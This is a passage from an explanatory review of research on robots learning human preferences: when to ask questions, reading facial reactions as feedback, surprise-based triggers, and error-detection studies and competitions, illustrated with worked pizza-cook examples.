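The teacher, though, was a program that never made a mistake. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that human errors do more harm with some types of question than with others. A clumsy demonstration may still complete the task, but if a person says "good" by mistake, the robot learns the opposite of what they meant. INQUIRE used the same β for every kind of answer, so with real people it might give too much weight to the questions that take the least effort to answer.

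An informative question can also mislead the person who answers it. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question asks the person to choose between a low path that ends at the stack and a high path that never reaches it. The robot learns about height from the answer, but anyone watching would think it still didn't know where the dishes went, and might spend time teaching it something it had already learned.

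In studies by Habibian and colleagues, people learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen purely to inform the robot than from random questions. The team then added a second term to the score, which favours questions that reveal what the robot has learned. The robot learned just as quickly, and people could follow its progress. This suggests that a question's value should include what the person learns from it, which the 0.20 in the pizza example leaves out.

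### Which spoon?

Fetching objects is a good test of asking under uncertainty, because the robot only has to find out which object the person wants. In *Robotic Social Feedback for Object Specification*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2015) put six household objects in front of a two-armed robot. A person requested one by speaking and pointing, and the robot could hand something over, wait or ask a question. If someone asked for a spoon when there was a white one and a green one, the robot might ask whether they wanted a white object. If they said no, it could then pick the green spoon.

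The robot's question about colour came from planning, not from a hand-written rule. The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the object the person had in mind. It kept a probability for each object and updated it with every word and gesture. It then looked a few steps ahead, sampled what the person might say or do next, and took the action with the highest expected reward.

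The trial, which Wu and colleagues call a proof of concept, had only six users. Asking cut the average time to deliver the right object from 17.3 seconds to 13.3. But the robot delivered the wrong object twice in 14 attempts when it could ask, compared with once in 13 when it couldn't.

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, by Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, describes a later version in which the robot asked by pointing at an item and saying "this one?" The robot gained 10 points for the right item and lost 12.5 for the wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting.

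Those numbers determine how confident the robot must be before it should stop asking. If it has narrowed the choice to two markers and is p sure of one of them, handing that one over now earns 10p − 12.5(1 − p) points on average. Asking first earns 10 − 6 = 4 points, if the answer is always right. The two are equal when p is 73%, so a robot that is 70% sure should ask and one that is 80% sure should not. In the 2015 version, handing over a wrong item lost 80 points and asking a question lost 4, which raises the threshold to 96%. Two robots with identical beliefs can therefore behave differently because their designers disagreed about how bad a mistake was.

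Whitney's team tested three policies with 16 people, who each made 54 requests. One robot never asked. Another always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% confident. The third asked when its plan favoured doing so. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons, so the robot could not tell from words alone which one the person wanted.

For half the participants, identical items sat 15 centimetres apart and the person stood 3.2 metres away. From there the two spoons are less than 3 degrees apart, while the pointing error in the robot's model was about 9 degrees. Here the selective robot was more accurate than the one that never asked, by 11.1% on average (p = 0.003). It was about half a second slower than the robot that never asked, not a significant difference, and about a second faster than the robot that always asked.

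For the others, the items were 45 centimetres apart and the person stood much closer, so pointing was usually enough. All three robots were more than 97% accurate, but the selective one was 3.28 seconds faster per request than the one that always asked. It was also no slower than the robot that never asked. When that robot was unsure, it could only wait, and people didn't immediately realize that it needed more input.

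Whitney and colleagues had expected constant asking to be the most accurate policy when the items were close together. On average it was slightly less accurate than selective asking, although the difference was not significant. The speech software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", and each extra question created another chance for that error. The robot's model treated a "yes" or "no" as 99% reliable, which was roughly right for what people said but too high once transcription errors were included, so the model overestimated the value of asking.

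This is good evidence that a robot can use its own uncertainty to decide when to speak, though the conditions were favourable. The participants had just requested something and were waiting for it, so a question did not interrupt anything else. They answered with speech and pointing, which are deliberate signals, so the robot did not have to interpret reactions such as frowns. The right answer was always one of six items the robot already had on its list.

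### Confident and wrong

The robot's model may leave out one of the person's preferences. Suppose it covers only the order of the toppings. The cook wants cheese before pepperoni but also hates having two tubs on the counter at once, so the cook sets the cheese aside whenever the robot brings it while the sauce is still out. After this happens three times, the robot, using the model from the earlier examples, wrongly becomes 95% confident that the cook wants pepperoni first.

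If the robot asked and the cook said "cheese", its belief in pepperoni would drop to just under 70%, so it would still fetch the pepperoni. It therefore calculates that the question has no value and doesn't ask. Two such answers would change its decision, but it never gets them because it doesn't ask the first question.

A gap in a robot's model doesn't always stop it from asking questions. Many of Whitney's participants said things like "the spoon to the left of the bowl", although the robot's language model couldn't interpret "left of". The words "spoon" and "bowl" matched different items, which presumably left the robot unsure, and it found the right item by asking. Six of the 16 participants thought afterwards that it understood such phrases. The dangerous gaps are those that make the robot misread evidence in the same direction each time, as with the crowded counter, because its confidence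 grows with every misreading.

The simulations behind this view could hardly have exposed the problem. Myers and colleagues gave their car 100 sets of preferences and tested it on 487 others, but all of them concerned the same few features of driving. None included a dislike of being next to lorries, and the car would probably attribute the choices of a passenger who felt that way to a preference for certain lanes. INQUIRE's simulated teacher also judged behaviour by the same features as the robot.

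In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023) tested a milder mismatch, in which the robot and teacher describe preferences in different forms. One form records only how much each feature matters compared with the others. Another also records the value the person wants, such as olives four centimetres apart rather than just "more space". Robots typically learned best when their form matched the teacher's. The form also changed which kinds of question the robot chose, so a poor model can distort the robot's questions as well as its conclusions. A user study with real teachers gave broadly similar results.

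One recent method looks for gaps in the evidence instead of relying on the robot's confidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. A robot using a standard learning method infers from this that distance doesn't matter, and later carries the coffee uncomfortably close to the keyboard.

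The mathematics shows why more thought about the same demonstrations won't help. Merker's team gives each feature its own β for how carefully the person attended to it:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp( sum over features of β × weight × feature value )

If the laptop's β is close to zero, its term vanishes whatever the weight is. A person who doesn't care about the laptop and one who wasn't thinking about it would give the same demonstrations, and a learner that assumes equal attention to everything will infer that the person doesn't care.

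Their system, ASQ, measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation among simulated robots, some of which pursued the feature and some of which ignored it. If the variation is closer to that of the robots that ignored it, ASQ flags the feature. It then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns from the original and new demonstrations, it assumes that the person paid attention to different things in each set.

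In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this learned people's preferences significantly better than random queries or passive data collection did. People also gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature than when it gave no guidance or only showed them its behaviour.

ASQ deals with one kind of confident error, in which the robot has the right feature but wrongly dismisses it. It still needs a list of candidate features to check, and if distance to the laptop isn't on that list, ASQ never measures how much that distance varies. Merker and colleagues use a language model to estimate which of the listed features are likely to matter. They note that language models can also generate such lists, which should make omissions rarer.

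A simpler precaution is to make the robot draw weaker conclusions from what the cook does. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, three set-aside tubs would raise its belief in "pepperoni first" to only 57%, and a question would be worth 0.33. But the robot would also ask unnecessary questions of cooks whose behaviour it had read correctly. Designers can calibrate a robot's confidence against its past mistakes, as some do for robots that plan with language models, but this helps only if its next mistake resembles the past ones.

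Even then, the robot can ask only about what its model covers. It asks whether the cook wants pepperoni or cheese first, and the cook truthfully says cheese. The robot brings the cheese while the sauce is still out, and the cook sets the cheese aside again. An open question, such as why the cook moved the tub, might reveal the real reason, but a robot whose model covers only topping order can't record it.

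## The case for asking when a reaction is unexpected

When a cook asks for cheese and then sets it aside, a robot that only knows about topping order can't work out why. It can still notice that the cook did something unexpected and ask about it.

In 2024, Candon proposed that a robot predict how people are likely to respond to an action in its context, and ask for feedback when the actual response is very different. In her example, a robot brings something to the workstation and predicts a smile, but the person keeps glancing at the recipe.

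The glances might mean, for example, that the person has forgotten a quantity or is checking whether the robot has skipped a step. A robot that tried to infer a preference from them would mostly be guessing. But it can tell a glance from a smile without knowing what the glance means, and it can ask the person to explain. So the robot uses the reaction only to decide when to ask, and learns from the person's answer.

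### Predicting a press, or noticing a change

A year earlier, Candon had outlined two other ways to use reactions. One is a model that predicts when someone is about to press "good" or "bad". The robot could count the predicted press as feedback, so the person could press less often, or it could check with them when it suspected they were unhappy. The other is a model that detects anomalies or changes in a person's nonverbal behaviour, which might mean they have an opinion about what the robot is doing.

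A press predictor that fitted its training data perfectly would miss the cook who frowns, glances at the "bad job" button and leaves it alone, because the data would label that moment "no press". Detecting this cook's reaction would require a different label, such as whether the person minded. Candon and her colleagues have explored ways for people to annotate their own reactions, which might provide one.

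The change detector needs no labels if it compares a person's behavior with their behavior a minute earlier. But it misses a cook who has scowled since the robot arrived, and when it does detect a change, it can't determine whether the robot caused it. The 2024 proposal improves on this by making the prediction depend on the robot's action. A glance at the recipe is expected between steps but unexpected just after the robot has delivered what the person asked for.

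Candon also considers what the robot should say. It could ask whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. Asking why is most likely to reveal that the person dislikes crowded counters. But asking why or what it should have done instead assumes that the robot made a mistake, which is awkward if it usually hasn't.

All of this is still a proposal. Candon's September 2026 dissertation does not test it and leaves ways of asking for feedback "in times of uncertainty" to future research. No later test seems to have appeared.

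### The trigger as a procedure

Candon doesn't specify how to measure the difference between the expected reaction and the actual one. A natural choice is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to what happened:

surprise = −log₂ P(reaction | action, context)

The unit is the bit. A reaction with a 1 in 2 chance carries 1 bit of surprise, one with a 1 in 8 chance carries 3 bits, and a certain one carries none. A deviation trigger built on this measure could work as follows:

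1. Before acting, the robot uses its reaction model to give a probability to each likely reaction, assuming that the person is content with the action.
2. It acts, and watches the person for a few seconds.
3. It looks up the probability of the reaction it saw and calculates the surprise.
4. If the surprise is above a threshold, it asks. Otherwise it carries on.
5. It uses the answer to update its belief about the person's preferences, and stores the reaction with the answer to improve the reaction model.

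Here is an invented reaction model for an action that the person is content with, and a threshold of 3 bits.

| Reaction | Probability | Surprise | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ingredient at once | 0.60 | 0.7 bits | No |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 1.7 bits | No |
| Glances at the recipe | 0.08 | 3.6 bits | Yes |
| Pushes the ingredient aside | 0.02 | 5.6 bits | Yes |

This rule would have helped the cook who hates having two tubs out at once, whose robot became too confident to ask. The deviation trigger would make the robot ask at the first, second and third tubs, however confident it had become about the pepperoni.

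The fifth step should make questions rarer. If the cook says that everything is fine and that they always check the recipe twice, the robot can raise its estimate of how likely a satisfied cook is to glance at the recipe, and stop asking about glances. But if a cook says "it's fine" out of politeness while pushing the tub away, the robot could wrongly learn that people push tubs away when they are satisfied.

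Even with a perfect reaction model, the robot would ask needless questions. In the table, a person who is content glances at the recipe or pushes the ingredient aside 10% of the time, so the robot interrupts them after one welcome action in ten. Raising the threshold to 4 bits would cut the interruptions to one in fifty, but the robot would then ignore the glances that motivated the proposal.

Designers would also have to decide how finely to sort reactions. Suppose someone splits "neutral" into ten slightly different faces, each with a probability of 0.03. Each face then has a surprise of 5.1 bits, so the robot will ask for feedback even when the person has barely reacted. A reaction missing from the model's data causes a similar problem, because a probability of zero makes the surprise infinite. The model needs to reserve a small probability for unforeseen reactions.

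The choice-based models that let a robot learn from task actions may not transfer well to detecting unexpected reactions, because a robot that expects people to be erratic will rarely find anything they do surprising. With β = 1 and two options, a person takes the less rewarding option 27% of the time. That choice carries only 1.9 bits of surprise, so nothing the cook did with the tub could reach the threshold. With β = 3, the same choice has a probability of about 5% and carries 4.4 bits.

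### How many questions would be warranted

Suppose the robot takes 40 actions during an evening, and the cook doesn't want 4 of them. The cook reacts unusually to half of the unwanted actions, and to a tenth of the rest, in line with the reaction model above. On average this gives:

| | Robot asks | Robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unwanted actions | 2 | 2 |
| 36 wanted actions | 3.6 | 32.4 |

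So the robot asks 2 warranted questions and 3.6 needless ones, and misses 2 unwanted actions. About 36% of its questions follow a real mistake, compared with 10% if it had asked the same number at random moments. The trigger is much better than chance, but nearly two thirds of the interruptions are needless.

More of the robot's questions are needless than warranted because wanted actions are nine times as common as unwanted ones. If the cook visibly reacted to every unwanted action, 53% of the robot's questions would be warranted, and it would ask 7.6 questions in the evening. Halving the rate of odd reactions to wanted actions would also raise the warranted share to 53%, but with only 3.8 questions.

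The share of needless questions also grows as the robot learns, because it makes fewer mistakes but the cook keeps glancing at the recipe. If only one action in 40 were unwanted, the robot would ask 0.5 warranted questions and 3.9 needless ones per 40 actions, so just 11% would be warranted. For the reaction model to stay useful, it has to improve along with the robot's behaviour, or the threshold has to rise.

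Given these odds, a robot would do better to start with a question that doesn't assume something went wrong than with "What should I have done instead?"

### "Is everything going according to plan?"

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot that monitors a person's speech and facial movements for signs of a possible error, asks whether everything is going according to plan, and then recovers. This is the closest working system to Candon's idea, although it looks for errors rather than preferences.

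*Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) describes an earlier detector by the same researchers that used only the face. Three times a second, software measures the intensity of 17 facial muscle movements, and a very small neural network classifies that moment as "error" or "no error". To keep a twitch from setting off an alarm, the detector then adds up the last 11 outputs, which cover about 3.7 seconds, giving more weight to those the network is confident about. It reports an error if the total reaches 6 out of a possible 11.

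To train the network, the researchers recorded 23 people teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta. Participants guided the arm by hand and thought they were programming it, but the researchers had scripted all its movements, including when it dropped the second box. The experimenter stayed out of the room because earlier work had found that people are more expressive with an experimenter present.

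In cross-validation, which tests a model on people whose data it hasn't trained on, the detector never missed the drop. It took about 3.25 seconds to report it, mostly because it had to wait for enough evidence. It also raised an average of 0.61 false alarms per trial. The recordings come to about 65 seconds per person, so at that rate half an hour of cooking would bring around 17 false alarms, too many for a robot to ask a question after each one.

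The researchers also left four people out of the training data. Two kept reacting whenever the robot picked something up. The other two said they noticed the error but showed no visible reaction, and a detector that relies on faces can't detect when people like them notice an error.

This detector learned what people look like when a robot has made an error, so it needed recordings of errors. Candon's robot would learn what people usually do after each of its actions, and ordinary cooking would provide most of the data. Stiber and colleagues tried anomaly detection, which is close to Candon's idea of looking for changes in behaviour, but they chose the simpler classifier because their 25 minutes of video contained only three minutes of reactions.

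According to Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Signal or 'Noise'*, a robot with this kind of detector can look for errors before the person reports them, and users view that more favourably than waiting for the report.

In the pasta experiment, 21 of the 23 people visibly reacted when the robot dropped the box, while the invented cook reacts to only half of all unwanted actions. But dropping a box is a more serious error than adding cheese at the wrong moment, which people may let pass without a visible reaction. A robot with a deviation trigger should probably keep its "bad job" button for such cases.

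Newer work could help build the reaction model. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) found that models can recognise the same person's reactions to repeated errors across varied interactions. It did not test the models on people who were not in the training data, so a robot may have to learn each household's reactions from scratch.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Cao, 2026) describes a competition that gave researchers raw video from two datasets. One shows 45 people reacting to failures by robots and humans. The other shows the faces of 29 people as they try to predict how an action will turn out, before anything has gone wrong. If a robot could read that kind of anticipation, it could ask for feedback before it made a mistake.

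### Trusting the model less

A robot whose prediction has failed can also respond without asking anything. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small drone can do this when it shares a room with someone walking. The drone uses the Boltzmann-rational model to predict the person's path, on the assumption that they will take the most direct route to a known destination. If the person walks around coffee on the floor that the drone hasn't detected, the prediction is wrong.

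Most researchers would describe the person's departure from the model as a lack of rationality, and lower β. Fisac and colleagues also lower β, but they interpret it as confidence in the model. Stepping around a puddle is perfectly rational, and the fault lies with a model that has no puddle in it. The drone keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it each time the person moves:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(person's action | β)

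When β is high, the drone predicts a narrow path for the person and flies close to it, but when β is low, it predicts that the person could go almost anywhere and keeps its distance. Between observations, the drone's belief drifts back towards all values of β being equally likely, so old evidence gradually loses influence.

The same update works for pizza. Suppose a robot assumes that the cook wants pepperoni first, but gives equal probability to β = 3, at which its model predicts this cook well, and β = 0.1, at which the model is nearly useless. Both tubs are on the counter, and the cook picks up the cheese. The probability of this is about 5% if β = 3 and 48% if β = 0.1, so the probability the robot gives to β = 3 falls from 50% to 9%. If the cook had picked up the pepperoni, that probability would have risen only to 64%. After the one failure, and ignoring any drift, the robot needs four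 correct predictions in a row to bring it back above 50%.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with the drone. They compared the drone with adjustable confidence to one that always relied on the model and one that never did. When the model was complete, all three performed about equally well. When there was a spill, the adjustable drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When the person walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adjustable drone arrived several seconds sooner.

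*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) later used a simpler version with only two values of β, one high and one low. By the same reasoning, it treats an action with a low probability under the model as a sign that the model has missed part of what the person intends.

Neither of these robots asks for help, but Fisac and colleagues suggest using falling confidence as a sign that the robot should re-estimate its model. Asking the person a question would be one way to do that. Falling confidence might be a better trigger for a question than a threshold on a single reaction, because the evidence accumulates. One glance at the recipe would lower the robot's confidence a little, and a person who "keeps glancing" would lower it a lot.

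The drone also has an easy alternative to asking, since it can fly around the person and lose only a few seconds. A kitchen robot that became similarly cautious would stop fetching things, which is worse than asking a question. The drone's method also assumes that the person ignores the drone, so it supports learning from failed predictions but is little help in predicting how a person will react to the robot itself.

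### Surprising reactions that have nothing to do with the robot

Suppose the robot brings the cheese and the cook sneezes. If the cook has a 1% chance of sneezing at any moment, the sneeze carries 6.6 bits of surprise, more than pushing the tub away does, so a robot following the procedure would ask about it. But the cook is equally likely to sneeze whether or not they want the cheese, so the sneeze gives the robot no information about what they want.

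Surprise depends only on how likely a reaction is when the person is content. To judge from a reaction whether the person wanted the action, the robot also needs to know how likely that reaction is when the person is unhappy. The next table adds invented figures for an unwanted action and applies Bayes' rule, still assuming that the cook doesn't want one action in ten.

| Reaction | If wanted | If unwanted | Chance that the action was unwanted |
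|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ingredient at once | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Glances at the recipe | 0.08 | 0.30 | 29% |
| Pushes the ingredient aside | 0.02 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Sneezes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |

(The sneeze can accompany any of the other reactions, so its probability is separate from theirs.)

A robot that used the last column would ignore the sneeze, and could then consider the value of a query. But the "if unwanted" column requires examples of people reacting to things they didn't want, and those are scarce. A trigger based on surprise alone was appealing partly because it doesn't need them.

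In real settings, many of people's reactions have nothing to do with the robot. A person playing a video game with a robot may frown because they just lost a life. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber and colleagues put an autonomous coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it, with no experimenter present. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, and people visibly reacted to all but one. But they also reacted to their phones, passers-by and each other.

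| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors that provoked it | Share of the 39 interactions in which it occurred outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

Based on these figures, a grimace is a good reason to ask, but a smile is not. The table may understate how informative a smile is in the seconds after a particular action, because its columns cover very different lengths of time. The first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds on average, while a whole interaction lasted more than five minutes. But a robot that expected a smile, as in Candon's example, could easily get one even after dropping the person's coffee capsule in front of them.

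Timing was also a problem. In the laboratory study with the pasta boxes, people's faces changed about half a second after the error. In the hallway, the delay averaged 18.8 seconds and varied widely. By then, a kitchen robot could have put down the cheese and fetched the olives, and it would ask about the olives when the person was reacting to the cheese.

Some of the unexpected reactions were positive. Among people who came back to the coffee robot, 43% reacted when it got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time", and another gave it a thumbs up. These reactions were unusual and were about the robot, but they gave it little reason to interrupt anyone to ask for feedback.

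Other reactions came from participants who thought the robot had made a mistake when it took two cups, which it did on purpose so that the drink wouldn't be too hot to hold. An error detector should probably ignore such reactions, but they may be the most useful kind for a robot that is trying to learn preferences. Asking would reveal whether the person dislikes the double cup or just didn't know the reason for it.

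Stiber and colleagues suggest using context to work out what a person is reacting to. A robot could follow the person's gaze, look for other possible causes in the scene, or give more weight to reactions that several people share. In a kitchen, the robot could then dismiss a frown at a stuck lid. It would have to use gaze carefully, however. The person in Candon's example is looking at the recipe, so a robot that counted only reactions directed at itself would never ask about the reaction.

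## How reliably reactions show what a person wants

When a cook sets the cheese aside, the movement is clearly about the cheese, but a frown may have nothing to do with the robot. Inferring preferences from reactions and asking for feedback when a reaction is unexpected both fail if people's faces reveal little about what they think of the robot's behaviour.

### What faces add to a questionnaire

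Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals*, looked for signs of preference in the faces of 194 people playing Space Invaders, an arcade game about shooting aliens. Each person played two online games beside a computer-controlled co-player while a webcam recorded them. The co-player helped the player before clearing its own aliens in one game, and only after clearing them in the other. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players whether the co-player was a partner or a rival. Afterwards, 116 players preferred the late help, 50 preferred the early help and 28 had no preference.

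The researchers then trained models to predict each player's answer. For every prediction they trained on the other 193 players, so the model had never seen the person it was judging. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "early" guesses that were right, say) with recall (the share of the players who preferred early help that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

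They calculated this score for each of the three answers and averaged the results. A model that always guessed "late" would be correct for 60% of the players but score 0.25, because it would get zero for the other two answers. Random guesses in the same proportions as the true answers scored 0.33.

Candon gives the best scores for four standard types of model. The facial data include gaze and head movement.

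| Type of model | Survey answers | Survey answers and faces | Best score with game or personal data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Facial data helped three of the models but hurt the fourth, which classifies a person by finding the most similar people in the data. Candon suspects that a few unusually expressive players and the large number of facial measurements reduced its performance. The support vector machine performed best with data from the game, such as scores and lives left.

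These gains are small, and the comparison probably overstates them. There were four ways of feeding in the survey answers and twenty ways of feeding in the facial data, so each score in the second column is the best of up to 80 combinations, while each score in the first is the best of only four. The best of 80 could beat the best of four even if the facial data carried no information. However, the researchers tuned the models' settings using survey answers alone, which should favour the first column. A few lucky guesses also matter at this scale, since identifying four more of the 28 players with no preference could raise a score by about 0.05.

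The survey answers remained the strongest predictors. In the random forest, the three most important inputs were how much players liked the co-player's behaviour, how annoying they found it and how competent it seemed. Combinations of facial measurements, including blinks and raised eyebrows, came fourth and fifth. This is unsurprising, because someone who has just rated how much they liked the co-player in each game has nearly stated their preference.

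But survey answers are explicit feedback, and every model in the study used them. Candon told AIhub that her team could predict preferences decently well from faces, gaze and head orientation alone, yet the dissertation reports no model that left out the survey answers. Its results suggest that adding faces to a questionnaire can help a little, but they don't show that faces could replace it.

A robot in a kitchen also has to know about specific moments, such as whether the cook minded getting the cheese just now. These models predicted only which of two whole games a player preferred. They used averages and other summaries of the player's face, which at most separated the co-player's visits from the rest of the game.

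### Working out what a frown is about

In a clip from the study that Candon often shows in her talks, a player suddenly looks confused and upset because an alien has just hit her spaceship. It is the first life she has lost, and she doesn't understand why her ship disappeared. Her expression looks like a clear complaint about the co-player, and a robot that counted it as feedback would wrongly attribute it to its own actions.

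A person's reactions to other things also make their reactions to the robot weaker evidence of what they want. Suppose a cook frowns after 40% of unwanted actions and 5% of wanted ones, and one action in ten is unwanted. A frown then raises the chance that the last action was unwanted from 10% to 47%. Now suppose the cook responds to the robot in the same way, but also has a 20% chance of frowning at something else after any action, such as a stuck lid or a text message. The robot will see a frown after 52% of unwanted actions and 24% of wanted ones, so a frown raises the chance that the last action was unwanted from 10% to only 19%.

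*Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why reactions are hard to interpret. The same expression can mean different things in different contexts, reactions arrive after varying delays, and people may be judging several things at once.

The meaning of a smile depends on context. In *Context2*, Candon and Vázquez imagine a robot helping someone prepare a meal. If the person smiles just after the robot hands them a spoon, they may be pleased with the help, but if the robot has only been standing there watching them, the same smile may mean they feel awkward.

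Candon and Vázquez also draw on psychologists who doubt that facial expressions have fixed meanings. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues disputes the assumption that people everywhere express and recognise particular emotions through the same facial expressions. Rachael Jack and colleagues argued in 2012 that facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal. If they are right, a robot can't assume that a frown means the same thing on everyone's face. The webcam study recruited only people living in the United States, so it can't show how much this matters for robots.

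People can judge several things at once, so Zhang's team had participants label their own reactions. A robot called Shutter, a small arm with a screen for a face, acted as a portrait photographer. It told jokes, changed its pose and took photos, and it didn't always choose the most useful action. Participants then watched videos of their sessions and rated each of the robot's actions for proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment. A joke can make someone laugh but delay the photo, so a single "good" or "bad" score would lose part of what the laugh meant.

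The recorded reactions helped predict these ratings, which is encouraging because the ratings concern single actions rather than a whole game. Each participant rated the robot's actions sometimes after each photo and sometimes after a set of three, and the delay affected how difficult they found the task. People's memory of why they reacted is therefore another source of error in the training data for these models.

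### Reactions weaken over time

People may also react less as they get used to a robot, an effect known as habituation. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two sets of recordings relevant to this. In the larger one, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot called Nao, for about 864 minutes of data. The smaller one has about 160 minutes of data from 40 people with the robot photographer.

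The researchers measured expressiveness by using software to rate the strength of each facial muscle movement and adding up the ratings. For the Nao games, they looked at the times when the robot's spaceship visited the player's side of the screen to help. It made three visits in each of games 3 and 4, and a single visit at the end of games 5 and 6. Players were significantly more expressive during each of the earlier visits than during the later ones.

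The robot's behaviour had also changed, though. In games 5 and 6 it visited only after clearing its own side, and it no longer reminded players aloud to give feedback, as it had in games 3 and 4. Either change could have made players less expressive. It is fairer to compare the first visit of game 3 with the last visit of game 4, because the robot was using the same strategy in both. Expressiveness also fell significantly between those visits, but players had never seen the robot cross over before the first one, so part of the drop may be surprise wearing off.

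With the robot photographer, people became less expressive over the 24 actions that led up to the six photos. The decline was statistically significant on all four measures the researchers tried, but it was slight, and the number of actions so far explained little of the moment-to-moment variation in expressiveness. Within each series of four actions before a photo, however, people generally became more expressive.

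The recordings average 12 minutes per person with Nao and four minutes with the photographer. They are too short to show whether reactions level off or keep fading over months in the same kitchen.

If a person's reactions faded even moderately, a model fitted on early data would underestimate the chance that an action is unwanted when the person doesn't react. Suppose a robot learns on its first evening that the cook frowns after half of all unwanted actions and a tenth of wanted ones. A month later, the cook frowns half as often in both cases. The robot starts with a 50% estimate that the cook minds getting the cheese first, then brings it first five times and sees no frown. Using the old frown rates, it calculates a 5% chance that the cook minds, but the current rates would give 23%.

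In this example, a frown would be as informative as before, because it has become half as likely in both cases. The error comes from the calm faces, which the old model treats as stronger evidence of approval than they are.

As reactions fade, a deviation trigger can also make the robot ask for feedback when nothing is wrong. If the cook smiled at nine deliveries out of ten on the first evening, a neutral face carries 3.3 bits of surprise, which is over the 3-bit threshold used earlier. The robot would then ask just because the cook had got used to it. Conversely, a robot that had learned to expect neutral faces might carry on when the cook was annoyed, because it could classify slightly tightened lips as neutral.

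Candon and colleagues conclude that models should account for the history of the interaction. A robot could give recent reactions more weight than old ones, but it would still need some way to tell whether a cook who has stopped reacting no longer minds or just isn't showing it.

### Detecting errors on unfamiliar faces

Much of the recent research is on detecting from people's reactions whether a robot has made a mistake, which is an easier problem than learning their preferences. Since 2024, teams have compared their methods on shared recordings in a series of competitions called ERR@HRI. The later editions tested the models on people who were not in the training data, like those a robot would meet in a new home.

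The second edition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both powered by large language models. Teams received data on faces, head movements, voices and words, and had to detect two kinds of error: departures from the system's intended behavior, such as failing to respond, and moments when the user interrupted to correct it.

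The organisers tested a baseline, a simple model for the teams to beat, on five people whose data it had not been trained on. It detected 40% of the system's errors, with 163 false alarms, and 29% of the moments when users cut in, with 97 false alarms. Working back from the published scores suggests that it found 34 of 86 errors and 9 of 31 interruptions, so about one in six of its error alarms and one in twelve of its interruption alarms were right.

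A robot that asked a question at every such alarm would be exhausting. When the organisers cut the recordings into short windows, the same baseline scored 97% accuracy at detecting users' corrections. But only about 3% of the windows contained a correction, so a model that never detected one would have scored about the same.

Two teams beat the baseline. Users did not react to every error, and better modelling cannot fix that.

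*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* describes the third edition, held in 2026. It reports results for a baseline model that predicts whether people are watching a failure or an uneventful clip. On nine viewers who were not in its training data, the model labelled nearly every clip a failure. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of clip equal weight, was 50.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

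The baseline did slightly better at reading people's expectations before an outcome. Given one viewer who expected trouble and one who expected success, it would tell which was which 56% of the time. All three teams with valid entries beat the baseline on at least one task, but the paper doesn't give their scores.

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that replacing a weak baseline with a better model would be enough. In the study, 40 people each had six scripted conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much, said too little or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each of its remarks, participants pressed a button to say whether they thought it had made a mistake. They reported a mistake in 27% of roughly 2,600 exchanges.

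Participants' own judgements are better evidence than a list of planned errors, because people don't always notice those or consider them errors. Janssens and colleagues used these judgements to train a model on facial expressions and head movements, but it barely beat chance. The same approach did recognise confusion in short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused, so it could detect strong expressions.

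Human raters who watched the conversations also found only around half of the robot's deliberate mistakes. This figure should be read with caution, because a rater who flagged half the exchanges at random would find about as many. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, and recommend that robots ask for feedback where they need it.

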